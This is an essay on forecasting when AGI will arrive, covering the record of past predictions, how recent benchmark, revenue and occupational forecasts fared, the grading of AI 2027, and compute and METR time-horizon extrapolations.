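### Counting the predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, counted predictions rather than selecting quotations, which can make any field look foolish. They used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date.

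Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year for human-level AI. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the 50% year if someone gave a year with that likelihood. A few people had predicted a date only for superintelligent AI or only for partial AI, and he entered those dates unchanged. The dataset therefore includes a small number of ASI forecasts among the AGI forecasts.

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions of when AI would arrive clustered 16 to 25 years ahead. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions they counted as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). They found less support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

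Their best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but it rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column that they had apparently used recorded *how* each person had reached a date. "Expert authority" in that column meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, appeared on the expert side. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied new figures by occupation:

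| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although some have very few members. Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". But among AI researchers who don't work on AGI, almost as many predicted more than 75 years.

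AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data that excludes survey results, duplicates and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, leaving 65 of the 95 predictions. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People predicting before and after 2000 expected AI to be about the same number of years away. However, the six predictions made before 1980 all put AI less than 30 years away, the overall median. If early predictors had been no more optimistic than later ones, this would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

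Armstrong and Sotala had also compared all the predictions with the 15 that had already failed. They found the two sets similar and suspected that recent forecasts shared the old errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1985, 1995 and 2005, ten people predict AI in 10 years, ten in 20 years and ten in 30 years. By 2010, 30 predictions have failed, 20 of them ten-year predictions and 10 of them twenty-year predictions. Failed predictions are mostly short ones even if people keep predicting in the same way, because the long ones haven't had time to fail. So if the failed predictions look like the whole set, recent predictions must differ from old ones in some way.

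### Why published dates tend to be early

Published predictions are a biased sample of opinion, because people who think AI is progressing quickly are more likely to choose a career in it, and the most optimistic may prefer to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this could make predicted dates decades too early. It cites a gap of roughly two decades between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers, and a further gap between AI researchers and outsiders. But it acknowledges that expertise could explain the gaps, since people who work on AGI may know something that others don't.

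Published predictions are also biased toward early dates, because someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. The way collectors record predictions can make this worse. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, and an earlier version of the MIRI dataset recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* compares public statements with surveys of similar people and estimates that such effects shift the median date earlier by less than a decade.

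The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 cleaned predictions came from three sources: 5 from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one interview series in 2011–12. The claim that AI researchers have always said "twenty years" is therefore based on a few dozen people, many of whom knew each other.

### What the rest of the field expected

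The best evidence of wider opinion is a poll from 1972, which the Edinburgh AI researcher Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on Sotala's behalf, lists when they expected AI at the level of an adult human:

| Years from 1972 | Respondents |
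|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this was further ahead than the median in almost every survey since, and that almost three-quarters of the respondents could still be right. The 50-year date has now passed too, so only 26 of the 63 respondents, or 41%, could still be right.

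The poll offered only five options, so someone who expected AI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the original article gives almost no details of the method and that Michie may not have run the poll himself. The poll also came 16 years after the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, when researchers had already been through years of slow progress, so it can't show what they thought in 1960.

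Predicting a late arrival could also serve researchers' interests. In June 1972 Michie and nine others met at the Villa Serbelloni in Italy to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, argues that participants who called it "too early" to speculate about the effects on society were being disingenuous, partly because their funding was under threat. The poll was separate from the meeting, but its respondents worked in the same climate.

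Some earlier researchers were sceptical too. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the prospect of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future". In 1961 he had suggested that tasks such as pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable function. This is a fair description of a modern neural network. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked "Will I live so long?" after listening to Minsky's hopes for the computers of 1961.

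In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a critique of AI for RAND, which Muehlhauser considers largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser also tried to guess what he would have believed at the time. He might well have shared the optimists' hopes if he had done fewer than 15 hours of research, mostly spent with them, but he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge.

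By 2006 many researchers had instead become very pessimistic. Müller and Bostrom obtained unpublished voting results from a conference that year marking fifty years since Dartmouth. When asked the earliest that machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of the 123 voters said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. If AGI arrives near the median dates in current surveys, most of these voters will have been much too pessimistic.

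### How much the failures should count

Until AGI arrives, a prediction that it will arrive by a given year can only be proved wrong. A prediction for 1980 has already failed, while one for 2040 is still open, and this would be true today whether AGI were coming in 2035 or 2135. An unbroken run of missed dates is therefore less damning than it sounds. The only predictions that could have been proved right so far are those that AGI would not arrive by some year, and people who collect predictions tend to leave them out.

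Nor is it necessarily irrational to keep saying "about twenty years". Suppose that AI has the same chance *p* of arriving in every year. The median wait *m* then satisfies

$$(1-p)^m=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

If an event has a 3% chance of happening each year, the median wait for it is about 23 years. If it hasn't happened after a decade, the median remaining wait is still about 23 years, because the forecaster assumes the yearly chance stays at 3% no matter how much time has passed.

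However, a forecaster who isn't sure about the 3% has good reason to lower it after such a long wait. If the chance of AGI arriving is 3% a year, the chance of getting from 1956 to 2026 without it is about 12%. At 1% a year, it is about 49%, so the wait favours the lower figure by about four to one. Strong evidence of recent progress could outweigh this. The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance is constant, which ignores everything that has changed since 1956, including the cost of computing.

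The record gives more reason to doubt confident dates from individuals. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts AGI does it a few times in a career and waits decades for the answer. Few of the old predictions came with probabilities, so we can't use them to check how often events that forecasters called 70% likely happened. Sarma and colleagues still list the lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

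The failure of an early forecast is also weak evidence against a later one that rests on different evidence. Some of the founders believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intelligence, so they saw progress in chess as progress towards everything else. A 1982 article in *Fortune* called this habit of treating a simple working program as the beginning of an intelligent machine the "first-step fallacy". A new forecast of general human-level ability based on one impressive demonstration deserves the same suspicion as Simon's. A forecast based on measurements across many kinds of work avoids Simon's mistake, though it could still be wrong for other reasons.

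## Have forecasts made since 2016 been too early or too late?

Most forecasts made since 2016 have underestimated AI test scores, but the best-known dates for AI replacing whole occupations have been too early. Forecasts that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now have been correct. Forecasts from this period are easier to judge than those of the 1960s because many include probabilities and concern events only a few years away. The events judged so far do not include the arrival of AGI or ASI.

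### Test scores and revenue

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI's best scores on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, they predicted 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, mostly because of one new model, Minerva. According to a comment under Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Eli Lifland, later a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, had posted a forecast that gave this result an even lower probability.

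Forecasters did better on MATH the next year. The top score reached 69.6% by June 2023, slightly below the median of Steinhardt's own registered forecast, as he reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The community forecast on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was too high, with a median of 76.3% and a lower quartile of 70.7%. But soon after the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% using a tool for running code, a result that didn't count because Steinhardt's rules banned calculators. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, Hypermind's forecasters were far too low for the second year running.

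The XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, included questions about the same two benchmarks. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four of the AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
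| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, the product of those ratios. But better language models produced all four, so it may be fairer to count them as one outcome, which would favour the experts' view by only about 3 to 1.

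The tournament's forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

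Forecasts made only a year ahead have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, most of whom came from the AI Digest's newsletter and social media following. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, which made them much more bullish than AI researchers in general.

| Measure | When they answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
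|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

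Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The revenue forecast was the least accurate. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure (the true one was about $6.4 billion), but many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

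### The panel and Todd's scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel has also underestimated AI on several measures. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that AI would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published by the institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five of 15 problems. A reader commented that earlier models had each solved one problem, but three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than those models combined.

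Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel and the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts by several groups with what happened over 18 months (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

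His clearest example is FrontierMath. He had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Some of Todd's figures differ from the institute's. For example, he says that AI solved 53% of the LiveCodeBench Pro problems by the end of 2025, while the institute gives 33%. The figures may refer to different models, or to different sets of problems, since the benchmark's problems change. Both are well above the 14% forecast for 2026.

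The difference matters more for the 80% time horizon. Todd says that most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached that in April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, made when the best measured horizon was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median but not the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

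Todd's overall conclusion should carry somewhat less weight because he is grading himself as well as others, 18 months is a short period, and most of his examples are measures that were already rising quickly. Anyone who assumed that fast trends would continue would have done well. But he also reports his own large errors, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

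### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys also estimate when AI will reach particular milestones. In 2016, they gave a median date of 2026 for AI writing a good high-school history essay. ChatGPT could plausibly do this when it launched in late 2022, about four years before the forecast date. This judgment is loose because it depends on what counts as a good essay.

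Forecasts for mathematical research seem to have been too late by a much wider margin. Todd reports that in December 2024 AI Impacts' respondents gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 AI appeared to have solved one of the seven, although full validation could take years.

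Other forecasters were closer, but still cautious. The median expert in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. At least one person, the AI commentator Aidan McLau, was too early. In 2024 he gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025.

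### Dates that were too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton was mainly thinking about reading scans, but radiologists also perform procedures and advise other doctors, so a program could beat them at reading scans without replacing them.

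Forecasts for self-driving cars were also too early. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Neither happened on time. Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities, but that took longer than Musk had promised.

Musk has made similar predictions about AI as a whole. In 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor graded this "mostly false" in *2025 in AI predictions*, but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk predicted that "digital superintelligence", which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", would arrive that year or "next year for sure", which means by the end of 2026.

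Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor graded this false in the relevant sense, because counting lines of code is a poor measure of who is doing the work. In January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer (2026). If Amodei had been talking only about Anthropic, his forecast would have been a few months too early. Amodei also said in January 2026 that AI was six to twelve months away from doing most software engineering from start to finish, a forecast that can't be shown to be wrong until January 2027.

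Anthropic has also made a broader prediction. It expects "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this prediction in a form outsiders could check and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to eighteen months. This rule fits Amodei's claim about code, at least at Anthropic, but Musk's claims about robotaxis were too early by much more than the rule allows.

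Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 in her collection overestimated AI, the opposite of Todd's finding. Both can be true because Todd relied mostly on surveys and panels, while Taylor collected notable public predictions, which she acknowledges lean towards early dates. The older published predictions also leaned early.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding in early 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

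The percentage is the real pace of progress relative to the scenario's, so at 50%, a gain that took six months in the scenario would take twelve in reality. The authors estimated a pace for each of 15 predictions, averaged these within categories such as compute and revenue, and then combined the categories. The result was 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average. Combining the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions are about compute, which would otherwise dominate the score. Their reason is sensible, but the result depends heavily on the choice to average by category first.

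The overall figure also hides large differences:

- **Software benchmark:** the scenario had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI reached an annualised $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- **Company value:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a level that the scenario's leading company had reached in June.
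- **Time horizons:** progress was 104% as fast as a central run of the project's original model, but only 66% as fast as the curve the authors first published, which contained an error.

The AI Futures Project also gave itself a low mark for its estimate of how much AI speeds up research. It had overestimated the speedup in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. In a reply to a reader, the project says the speedup had only reached its early 2025 estimate by about late 2025. The low mark therefore comes mostly from a wrong starting point, and is weaker evidence about how fast the speedup is growing.

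By October 2026, Todd was reporting an updated range of 70–90%. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company was earning an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, compared with about $65 billion for Anthropic. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, an AI newsletter, one of the scenario's authors explained that an earlier 80% score for the companies' finances was an average of revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, and valuation, which was behind it.

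How to judge the 70–90% figure depends partly on what kind of forecast the scenario was. Todd describes it as the authors' most likely path, which came earlier than their median dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. He also says the team accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for more detail. A scenario that specific was almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so progress slightly slower than it described is a fairly good result.

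The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the scenario has done much worse. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used figures that OpenAI and Google had released on how AI performed on the companies' own research tasks. He calculated that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while the original scenario implied tasks more than 100 times as long.

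Part of that gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the particular job, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That still leaves another tenfold gap, even though Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. So the scenario's forecast of time horizons scored well on tidy benchmark tasks, but it may not hold for the research that is supposed to produce superintelligence.

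### Why the errors differ

Benchmark scores often stay low for a while, climb quickly and then level off near the top. Todd says he hadn't fully understood how significant small early gains are. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, as does going from 10% to 20%. If a forecaster sees a two-point gain at the bottom and expects another two points next year, the forecast will be much too low. Near the top, forecasts can be too high. Some of Epoch AI's respondents expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to keep climbing to about 90%, but they stopped at 81%.

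Todd also says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge, but the faster trend continued. Judging by the reasons they gave, the respondents who underestimated Cybench scores made a different mistake. Some relied on how difficult the benchmark seemed instead of extending its trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking.

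Replacing a worker is harder than raising a benchmark score because the remaining failures matter more. A model gets credit for each benchmark problem it solves, but a self-driving taxi that can handle 80% of journeys still needs a driver. Regulators, insurers and customers also have to accept the product. Forecasters who use trends in test scores to predict when a job will be automated leave out these obstacles, which may be why their dates are too early even when they are right about the technology.

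The economy has changed more slowly still. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at an annual rate of $100 billion, about a third of one percent of US GDP, so revenue could beat every forecast without visibly affecting growth. Todd and most other forecasters expected little change in GDP or employment by now, and they have been right. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, agrees that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were correct, but says that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling.

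A forecast of small effects by 2026 is also easy to get right, since companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. There may be early signs of change among young workers. Observer cites an unemployment rate of 5.7% for recent American graduates in late 2025, compared with 4.4% overall, but a weak hiring market could also cause this difference.

### How far the lessons carry over to AGI and superintelligence

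Skill at forecasting benchmarks doesn't seem to be tied to any particular view of AGI. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate about 2025. This is possible because two people can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean. For example, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it, so a high score does little to settle his disagreement with Lifland.

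Similarly, in the XPT, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. The tournament's earliest deadline for AGI is 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. AI experts gave 9%, but Hadshar shows that only five of them answered.

The errors in forecasting benchmarks should still change some AGI forecasts. A forecaster who put AGI in 2050 because advanced mathematics seemed decades away no longer has that reason and should probably choose an earlier date. The errors are much weaker grounds for changing a 2050 forecast based on robots being clumsy or companies being slow to change.

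There is no simple way to convert a wrong benchmark forecast into a new AGI date. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to take more than five years to reach 97% on FrontierMath, but it almost reached that score in about 13 months, roughly five times as fast. Dividing the institute's 24-year forecast for AGI by five would move its median from 2050 to about 2031. That calculation assumes that progress on everything else AGI requires will speed up as much as progress on one mathematics test did, and evidence from occupations and the economy suggests otherwise.

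Superintelligence is beyond anything forecasters have been scored on. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that success on METR's software tasks doesn't show that a model is an important step towards broad superintelligence. The grading of AI 2027 is limited in a similar way, because it covers only the part of the scenario before AI takes over research. It nevertheless applies the 65% pace measured there to the rest. The scenario put coding automation about 21 months after publication, and dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 months, or late 2027. The same method puts superintelligence in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

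The first of those dates extrapolates from measured progress. The second also depends on how quickly AI improves once it is doing the research itself, which progress in 2025 doesn't directly measure. That improvement could be much faster or slower than in the scenario, even if every prediction for 2025 had been exactly right.

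## What evidence does an AGI forecast rest on?

AGI forecasters use three main kinds of evidence: how fast the inputs to AI are growing, how well AI does on tests, and what happens when people use it at work. In 2020, the most detailed forecasts started from computing power, or "compute", which is the main input. More recent ones often start from METR's time horizons. These show a clear trend but mostly cover software tasks, so forecasters must make several more assumptions to get from the trend to AGI.

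### Dates from computing power

In the best-known compute forecast, the 2020 "biological anchors" report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive. She used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. She then projected how much computation a developer could afford in each future year as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. Cotra was very unsure of the required amount, so she spread her probability over a wide range of values. Her median date was around 2050.

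The basic arithmetic is simple. If training needs $N$ times as much compute as the largest run so far, and the largest run grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait in years is

$$\frac{\ln N}{\ln g}$$

According to Sarma and colleagues, the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, compute would rise a thousandfold in about four years, and a tenfold error in estimating how much AGI requires would move the forecast date by about a year and a half. But budgets can't grow that fast indefinitely. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the same error would move the date by almost six years. Estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by several factors of ten, so at the slower rate, the choice of estimate can move the forecast by decades.

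Spending and algorithmic efficiency (how much capability developers get from each unit of compute) then grew faster than Cotra had assumed. In 2022 she moved her estimate earlier, and a 2025 analysis with newer data gave a central date of around 2030. Neither revision tested her main assumption that a system trained with brain-scale compute would be capable enough. Moravec's forecast had a similar weakness, although Cotra improved on his method by counting the compute needed for training.

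### How METR measures a time horizon

It's hard to turn a benchmark score into a date, partly because models often get close to the maximum within a year or two. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, got around this by putting easy and hard tasks on a single scale, the time a skilled person takes. Their method has five steps:

1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, and the longest task takes about 30 hours.
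2. They had skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks. They rated each task by the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks they estimated the time themselves.
3. They ran each AI model about eight times on every task and marked each run as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success on a task of any length.
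5. They plotted the models' horizons against their release dates and fitted a straight line to the logarithms.

The curve in step 4 is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Across the leading models, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues trust this growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because if the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long but the growth rate is about the same.

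A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. People often misread the two hours as the time the model spends working. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. The success rate is also an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

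Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern when they reanalysed METR's data on 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. A company could therefore learn which tasks to hand over, which makes a 50% horizon more useful than it sounds. But rerunning a model on a task it has failed often won't help.

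### Is the trend speeding up?

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the doubling times:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both sets of tasks show faster progress in recent years, but how much faster depends on which tasks METR includes. Switching to the new tasks lowered the measured time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes progress between the two models look faster. The long tasks that separate the best models are the least well measured. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time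 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, between the 89-day and 131-day figures.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined: METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and checked how well they predicted later results. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, so the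 exact rate is uncertain.

The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025, so a point has no meaning outside the index. The ECI can show that AI as a whole is improving faster, but forecasters can't use it to predict a date for AGI unless somebody decides which score counts as AGI.

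The fourth measure, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. There may also be too little early data to detect a change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

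Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, but this probably didn't cause the apparent acceleration. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's underlying ability and rescaled it, the results almost matched METR's published horizons. METR's trend line seems to follow ability well, but its minutes and hours are less exact than they look.

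### Extrapolating to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to start being useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the background to a job as a new colleague does. If the horizon is now $h$ hours and doubles every $D$ months, the wait in months is

$$D\times\log_2\frac{167}{h}$$

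METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached that limit in spring 2026. The model's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 3.1 hours.

| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon of 16 hours | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
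| 80% horizon of 3.1 hours | 5.8 | 17 months | 23 months | 40 months |

If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months from May 2026, AI would succeed at month-long tasks 50% of the time by July 2027 and 80% of the time by April 2028. If it doubles every seven months, those dates would be May 2028 and September 2029. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used the seven-month trend, and their central estimate for reaching 50% success was mid-2029. The same trend now gives a date about a year earlier because progress since then has been faster.

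The starting point could also be wrong. If the true horizon were a tenth of the measured one, AI would need another 3.3 doublings, which would add 13 months at the faster rate or 23 at the slower one. A bigger worry is the lack of data for the last part of the extrapolation, since METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising with length in the same way beyond that point. Month-long tasks could be barely harder for AI than week-long ones, or much harder.

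### From software tasks to AGI

An AI that can do a month of software work might still be far from AGI. To get from one to the other, a forecaster has to assume that:

- progress carries over from software to other work;
- AI becomes reliable enough to use without constant checking;
- it can cope with messier tasks than METR's;
- it does all this at an acceptable cost;
- the inputs to AI keep growing until then.

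People who expect AGI soon and people who don't can agree about the trend while disagreeing about everything on this list.

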